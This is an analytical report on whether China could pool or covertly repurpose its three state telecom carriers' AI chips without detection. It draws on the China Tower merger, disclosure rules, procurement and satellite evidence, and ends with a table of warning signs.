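Beijing could hardly move the three carriers' AI chips into one company without outsiders noticing. When it last pooled assets from all three, the press reported it eleven weeks before the new company existed, and the carriers later published the price. Beijing could far more easily hide a change of user, in which the carriers keep their chips but run them for someone else.

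### How three sets of phone towers became one

Until 2014 each carrier built its own phone towers, and some places had two or more side by side. The industry ministry and SASAC had been telling the carriers to share towers since 2008. TowerXchange's *China’s independent towercos fight for legitimacy and a fair competitive market* reports that the two bodies then led the creation of a joint tower company, with approval from the General Office of the State Council.

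In public, officials played down their part. At a press conference, a Hong Kong reporter pointed out that the heads of the ministry and SASAC had both attended the launch. The ministry's spokesman, Zhang Feng, then called the company an "exploration" by the three carriers and said the ministry supported it, according to a transcript from 国务院新闻办 (2014), the State Council's press office.

The plan became public through a leak. According to *Telecom operators dial up cooperation* (Shen, 2014), the news site Caijing.com reported the plan, and the ministry then confirmed on the evening of 30 April that the carriers were in talks. China Mobile confirmed the talks the same evening, while China Unicom said the parties had not yet reached an agreement.

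The carriers founded the company, soon renamed China Tower, on 15 July 2014 with 10 billion yuan of capital. At first it handled only new towers. China Mobile told investors that the partners were "at a preliminary stage" in considering whether to hand over existing assets, according to the legal news service Out-Law. Zhang, at the ministry, disclosed more than China Mobile did, saying on 24 July that he expected the carriers to have their existing towers valued and transferred.

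The transfer took another 15 months. Out-Law (2014) reported in December that the carriers had held talks with the ministry on a list of towers and aimed to hand them over by 31 August 2015. They signed the deal on 14 October and passed ownership to China Tower on 31 October, two months late.

The prices in China Tower's prospectus (2018) add up to 203.5 billion yuan:

| Carrier | Paid to the listed company and its subsidiaries (billion yuan) | Paid to the unlisted parent and its subsidiaries (billion yuan) |
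|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 102.7 | 13.0 |
| China Unicom | 54.7 | 0.03 |
| China Telecom | 30.1 | 3.0 |
| Total | 187.5 | 16.0 |

China Tower paid for more than half of the 200 billion yuan of equipment with new shares and had until the end of 2017 to pay most of the rest. China Reform, an asset-management company that SASAC had set up, bought 6% of China Tower for 7.8 billion yuan. Beijing therefore needed very little cash up front to pool the equipment, and it could finance a pool of AI chips the same way.

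China Mobile gave its shareholders detailed financial information about the transfer of its towers to China Tower. Its *Transfer of Telecommunications Towers and Related Assets to China Tower* (2015), published on the day of signing, gave the towers' appraised value (116.4 billion yuan, against a book value of 96.9 billion), the price formula, the conditions and the handover date. The company reported the handover in *Completion of the Transfer of Telecommunications Towers and Related Assets* (2015) and the final price in *Final Consideration in Relation to the Transfer of Telecommunications Towers* (January 2016).

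The number of towers was harder to find. TowerXchange's *China Tower Company absorbs 1mn towers* found no official count in press coverage, and estimates ran from 765,000 to 1.5 million. TowerXchange's *China Tower Corporation's valuations from inception to future IPO* later cited a Caixin report of 1.52 million towers, at a total price 14% above the one in the prospectus. After a similar deal for AI chips, outsiders would probably know what the chips cost but have to guess how many there were.

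The deal took 18 months from the leak to the handover. That delay is acceptable for steel towers, but AI chips are usually out of date after about five years, so a merger at the same pace would use up nearly a third of their working life. The carriers kept operating throughout. China Mobile continued to use the towers before it had agreed on a rent, and Caixin Global's *Wireless Carriers Connect With Tower Operator* (2018) describes all three carriers announcing new lease terms on the same evening in February 2018. A chip merger could also avoid disrupting customers, at least at first.

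### Pipelines, clouds and cars

Beijing used much the same method for oil and gas pipelines, and the whole process was public for a year and a half. In March 2019 a Party reform commission chaired by Xi Jinping publicly approved a national pipeline company, and the state founded it that December as PipeChina. In July 2020 PetroChina and Sinopec announced that they would hand over pipelines and related assets worth about 390 billion yuan in return for shares and cash. Their shareholders voted on the deals in September, and PipeChina took over on 1 October.

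China Telecom's cloud business has brought in other central enterprises as shareholders without a merger. In 2022, two electronics groups, China Electronics Corporation (CEC) and China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), and two state investment companies, China Reform and China Chengtong, bought minority stakes in its cloud subsidiary. China Telecom kept control. China Mobile and China Unicom, which run rival clouds, did not take part, so the deal added state shareholders but not the other carriers' machines.

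China Changan Automobile Group, one of the two central enterprises created in 2025, was split off from an arms maker that owned listed companies. Those companies told their shareholders in February that the parent was discussing a restructuring, almost six months before the new group opened. The other enterprise, China Yajiang Group, had no listed business to absorb. It appeared in July, when work began on the huge Tibetan dam it was set up to build.

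Beijing can therefore create a company from scratch with little or no warning. It has much less control over the timing when it builds one from the assets of listed companies, because those companies must inform their shareholders.

### Is there a central enterprise for computing?

As of early December 2026, no central enterprise for computing appears to exist, and no official seems to have publicly proposed one. The nearest thing is China National Data Group, which the government launched on 20 October 2026. Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026) counts it as the 100th central enterprise and says its job is to develop and use data, including supplying datasets for AI. 新京报, a Beijing newspaper, reported that SASAC published a notice of the company's creation on the day of the launch.

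China launched National Data Group publicly. Tao and Ma (2026) report in *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang attended the launch and told the company to speed up work on data infrastructure. That work could eventually include computing, but the article does not mention AI chips.

SASAC's general policy leaves room for a merger of state computing businesses. According to Jiang, its head of enterprise reform, Lin Qingmiao, said in January 2026 that SASAC would support innovative companies in combining similar businesses. A single state cloud company would fit that description. In the summer, 中国证券报 reported that SASAC was still telling company heads to get recently merged and newly formed groups running properly. More mergers therefore seem likely, even if computing isn't among them.

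For now, Beijing is openly using the national computing network to connect computers with different owners. 东方财富网's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) relays a state television report that more than 20 organisations that schedule computing jobs had joined a national trial platform by late August. The platform monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS of computing capacity at 16-bit precision, about two-thirds of the national total in June.

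The industry ministry has a related scheme for particular industries. *国家算力互联互通“1+M+N”行业节点培育名单公布* (朱 and 李, 2026) reports that the ministry chose 38 consortia from 245 applicants. One consortium brings together China Southern Power Grid, China Telecom's parent and the State Power Investment Corporation. Each company keeps its own assets. China Telecom is to manage computing from many sources through its scheduling platform, and the others are to provide power-industry expertise and clean electricity.

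These projects give officials a much better view of the country's AI chips than outsiders have. They are also plausible cover for a more ambitious effort, since a platform that finds idle AI chips for factories could later find them for a national lab.

### What the listed carriers have to publish

All three carriers are listed in both Hong Kong and Shanghai, so they must publish half-year results and audited annual accounts. The accounts have to include revenue, spending on equipment, large commitments and the value of assets. They would eventually reflect a sale of AI chips, but they group the chips with phone masts, cables and ordinary servers.

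The most useful figures for tracking AI compute are largely voluntary. Accounting rules don't require China Mobile to report 112,700 PFLOPS or say that more than 90% of its in-service resources are in use, so it could leave both figures out of its next results. Investors would ask why, but the company could say that it had switched to counting tokens.

The rules are stricter for large deals. In Hong Kong, a company compares the size of a deal with its own size, using ratios based on total assets, revenue, market value and other measures. If any ratio reaches 5%, the company must announce the deal, and at 25% its shareholders generally get a vote. China Mobile's tower sale fell between those thresholds, so the company had to publish the terms but didn't need shareholders' approval.

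The thresholds for disclosure and a shareholder vote are much lower for deals with a controlling shareholder. A listed carrier must normally announce a sale to its parent once the sale reaches 0.1% on any measure, and at 5% the independent shareholders vote on it. China Mobile followed these rules when it bought assets from a subsidiary of its parent (*Acquisition of the Target Assets and Businesses from China TieTong Telecommunications Corporation*, 2015).

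Hong Kong's rules do not treat two companies as connected just because the Chinese state owns both, so a carrier could keep a sale to a new state company quiet more easily than a sale to its own parent. In the tower deal, none of China Tower's shareholders counted as a connected person of another, even though all were ultimately under SASAC. A new central enterprise for computing would probably also count as unconnected, so the 5% limit would apply.

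China Mobile could perhaps sell its entire AI fleet to another state company without reaching the limit. An earlier estimate assumed 100 billion yuan for a fleet of 112.7 EFLOPS, or about 0.9 billion per EFLOPS. At that price, the 34 to 74 EFLOPS that China Mobile probably owns cost 30 to 66 billion yuan when new. That is roughly 1.5% to 3.3% of the company's total assets, which are about 2 trillion yuan.

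The other two have less room. At the same price, China Telecom's own chips cost about 63 billion yuan, or 7% of its total assets, and China Unicom's cost up to 40 billion, or 6%. The chips will have lost value since purchase, but the market-value test is harder for these two carriers because their shares are worth much less than their assets. Merging all three fleets would therefore probably force at least one carrier to publish terms, which would be enough to reveal the plan. Splitting the sale into smaller deals wouldn't help much, since the exchange can add together related deals made within a year.

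Hong Kong law also requires listed companies to publish, as soon as they reasonably can, information that would move their share price. China Mobile could argue that information about its chips wouldn't do so, because intelligent computing brought in only 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. That argument would be weaker for a company that has told investors computing is its future.

### Tenders, permits and satellite images

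The carriers leave many traces before a chip starts running. They buy through public tenders, and a single notice showed that China Mobile had chosen Huawei's chips. Economic Information Daily's *企业深化产业布局 算力网有望拉动4万亿元投资* (2026) counts more than 150 public contract awards for data centres worth at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026.

Local authorities must also approve new sites' land, energy use and grid connections. The same article reports that China Unicom had registered a 5.1 billion yuan AI centre in Wujiang, near Shanghai, and that a China Mobile centre in Wuhan has an installed capacity of 2,876 PFLOPS, in eight rooms with more than 700 cabinets. Local governments and provincial subsidiaries like to advertise such projects, which makes it harder for Beijing to keep a national total secret.

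Company registers could also reveal a merger. In August 2026 Securities Times reported that China Mobile had set up an AI computing company for the Yangtze delta, apparently relying on Qichacha, which republishes official company records. If the three carriers created a joint company, its name, shareholders and legal representative would normally appear on such services within days. Foreign access to them has become less reliable since 2022, though, so analysts outside China might depend on Chinese reporters to notice the new company.

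Satellite images are best for finding large new sites. Epoch AI has used them to estimate the size of campuses belonging to VNET and Huawei. Cooling equipment and substations show roughly how much power a building can use, and construction usually takes long enough to be photographed several times. But China Mobile says it built its Zhongwei hub in three months, so an analyst who checked only twice a year could see only the finished building.

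Satellite images can't show who owns the chips inside a data center or what the chips are computing. One full of Huawei cards looks the same from above whether China Mobile rents them to a hospital or a secret lab trains a model on them.

China's experience with supercomputers suggests that such a secret would be hard to keep for long. In 2021 Chinese state institutions had two machines that could perform a quintillion high-precision calculations per second, but they submitted neither to the TOP500, the public ranking of the world's fastest computers. Specialists abroad knew about both before the end of the year, partly because researchers wanted credit for work they had done on one of them and published it.

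### What could stay hidden

The carriers' unlisted parent companies are an obvious place to hide AI chips because they don't have to publish the accounts that a listed company does, though a parent that sells bonds must disclose some information to its lenders. The parents have owned equipment directly, including 16 billion yuan of towers that they sold to China Tower.

China Mobile's parent also has money of its own. It owns 68.67% of the listed company, which has about 21.7 billion shares in issue and declared an interim dividend of 2.51 yuan a share for the first half of 2026. The parent's portion is roughly 37 billion yuan, almost as much as the listed company planned to spend on computing in the whole year. The parent has to pass some of its income to the state and has other uses for the rest, but it could buy a large cluster without borrowing.

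The parent would still need somewhere to put the cluster. If it rented space, power or engineers from the listed company, the rules on connected transactions would apply again, and the listed company would normally have to publish a yearly limit on the payments. The cluster would be hardest for outsiders to notice if the parent kept it in its own building and ran it with its own staff.

The carriers could also use secrecy exemptions to hide a customer or the purpose of a contract. Since July 2025, China's securities regulator has explicitly exempted state secrets from the disclosures it requires of mainland-listed companies. Defence companies have long been allowed to hide the names of military customers or combine contracts into totals. Hong Kong's securities regulator can also waive the duty to publish price-sensitive information if publishing it would break the law elsewhere.

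Secrecy exemptions are less useful for hiding a whole merger. Moving a carrier's AI fleet off its books would change its reported spending, depreciation and revenue, and analysts who cover the company would ask why. Beijing could order the carriers not to answer. It could also suspend trading in their shares or buy out the public investors, but either step would attract far more attention than the merger itself.

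Military contracts would give a carrier a good reason to invoke secrecy. China's armed forces publish many unclassified tenders but invite only approved suppliers to bid for classified work. A carrier could report the income from a classified contract under cloud services or government customers, where it would be a small part of a very large total.

### Why a change of user is the hardest case

The disclosure rules apply mainly to purchases, sales and changes of shareholders, and a change of user involves none of these. The carrier still owns the same chips in the same building, reports the same total capacity, and can truthfully say that more than 90% of it is in use.

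The financial effect would also be hard to spot. If China Mobile gave a fifth of its AI fleet to a state lab for free, it would lose about 1.1 billion yuan of revenue in half a year, or 0.2% of the total, and at most about 1.3% of its profit. If the lab paid the normal price, perhaps with a government grant, China Mobile would lose nothing.

A fifth of what the three carriers probably own is 30,000 to 38,000 H100-equivalents. If all these chips could train one model for 150 days at 35% of peak speed, they would perform about 1.3 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a seventh of a frontier training run. The real figure would be lower because the chips are spread over many sites. At today's scale, Beijing could therefore hide a useful research program in the carriers' fleets, but not a frontier run.

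A large change would be hardest to hide from customers. Thousands of companies, hospitals and city offices would have their computing jobs delayed or their contracts cut. Many belong to the state and would keep quiet if told to, but their suppliers and staff would talk to each other. Outsiders might still misread what they heard. A customer who couldn't get chips in 2026 had no reason to suspect a secret lab, because the market had gone from surplus to shortage that year, according to a computing entrepreneur quoted in *布局万亿新赛道 共织算力“一张网”* (Shanghai Securities News, 2026).

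New chips avoid that problem. If China Mobile doubles its capacity in each of the next two years as planned, it could reserve part of every delivery and never offer it for sale, without taking anything away from existing customers. Because the company reports utilisation only for "in-service" resources, it could leave the reserved chips out of that figure too. The best clue would again be a fall in revenue per chip, which outsiders could see only if China Mobile kept publishing both capacity and computing revenue.

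The researchers would be harder to hide than the machines. The carriers would need experienced people from private labs, who have colleagues, publication records and rivals who track them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded they were working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence in AI, because commercial labs often stop publishing to protect their products.

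### Military and security links

The US Department of Defense put the parents of China Mobile and China Telecom on its first list of Chinese military companies in June 2020, added China Unicom's parent that August, and still listed all three in January 2025. The New York Stock Exchange removed the carriers' shares in 2021, after a presidential order banned Americans from investing in companies on the list.

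The legal basis for the listing is broad. Under Section 1260H of the 2021 defence budget law, a company qualifies if the Chinese armed forces own or control it, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military organisations. The second category can include companies affiliated with the industry ministry, which regulates the carriers. The department doesn't normally publish its reasons for naming a company, so the listing is poor evidence that the armed forces use the carriers' AI chips.

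The work for the police is better documented. The carriers have built networks and video storage for surveillance programs such as Sharp Eyes, which connects cameras in towns and villages. China Tower has found similar customers since the merger. Its prospectus listed the government's "Safe Cities" program as a source of future demand, and its *Interim Report 2026* shows half-year revenue of 3.2 billion yuan from tower-mounted monitoring, for purposes such as farmland protection and disaster alerts. Such systems analyse images with AI models, most of them small.

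There is little public evidence that the military uses the carriers' AI compute. CSET has used published tenders to trace AI purchases by the armed forces, but no widely known notice shows them training models on a carrier's 10,000-card cluster. CETC, a major maker of military electronics, is an investor in China Telecom's cloud subsidiary. Its minority stake doesn't entitle it to use the machines, though it might make a private arrangement easier.

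Military use also wouldn't show that Beijing was consolidating compute. The armed forces could rent a few thousand chips to analyse satellite images without changing how the rest of the fleet was used. Analysts who found a secret contract would still need to know how many chips it covered and whether anyone was using them for frontier models.

### Signs to watch

Every sign in the table has an ordinary explanation, so two or more appearing together would be much stronger evidence than any one alone. The most worrying combination would be well-known researchers leaving private labs for a carrier just as that carrier took a large block of chips off the market.

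| What would be seen | Where | How soon | Innocent cause that would look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden fall in the AI capacity offered to customers | Cloud price lists, customers' complaints, slower model services | Days to weeks | A chip shortage or a surge in demand |
| Capacity growing much faster than computing revenue | Half-year and annual results | Two to eight months | Price cuts, idle chips, or sites that have only just opened |
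| A carrier no longer reporting capacity or utilisation | Half-year and annual results | Up to seven months | A switch to another measure, such as tokens |
| A sale of chips or computing subsidiaries to a parent | Hong Kong and Shanghai exchange filings | Usually within days of signing | Tidying up businesses that overlap |
| A new central enterprise or joint company for computing | SASAC notices, company registers | The same day to a few weeks | A regional subsidiary, or a cloud company that sells to anyone |
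| A very large order for one type of chip at one site | Procurement portals, chipmakers' accounts | Weeks to months before the chips run | A bulk discount, or an order for a big commercial customer |
| A site of 350 megawatts or more with no known tenant | Land and energy filings, satellite images | Usually six months to two years before it is full | A landlord building for ByteDance or another private company |
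| Private-lab researchers moving to a carrier or state lab | Author lists, job sites, Chinese technology press | Weeks for famous names, up to a year for others | Better pay, job security or a joint research project |
| Several leading researchers no longer publishing | Conference papers, open-source releases | Six months to a year | Commercial secrecy, or a move into management |
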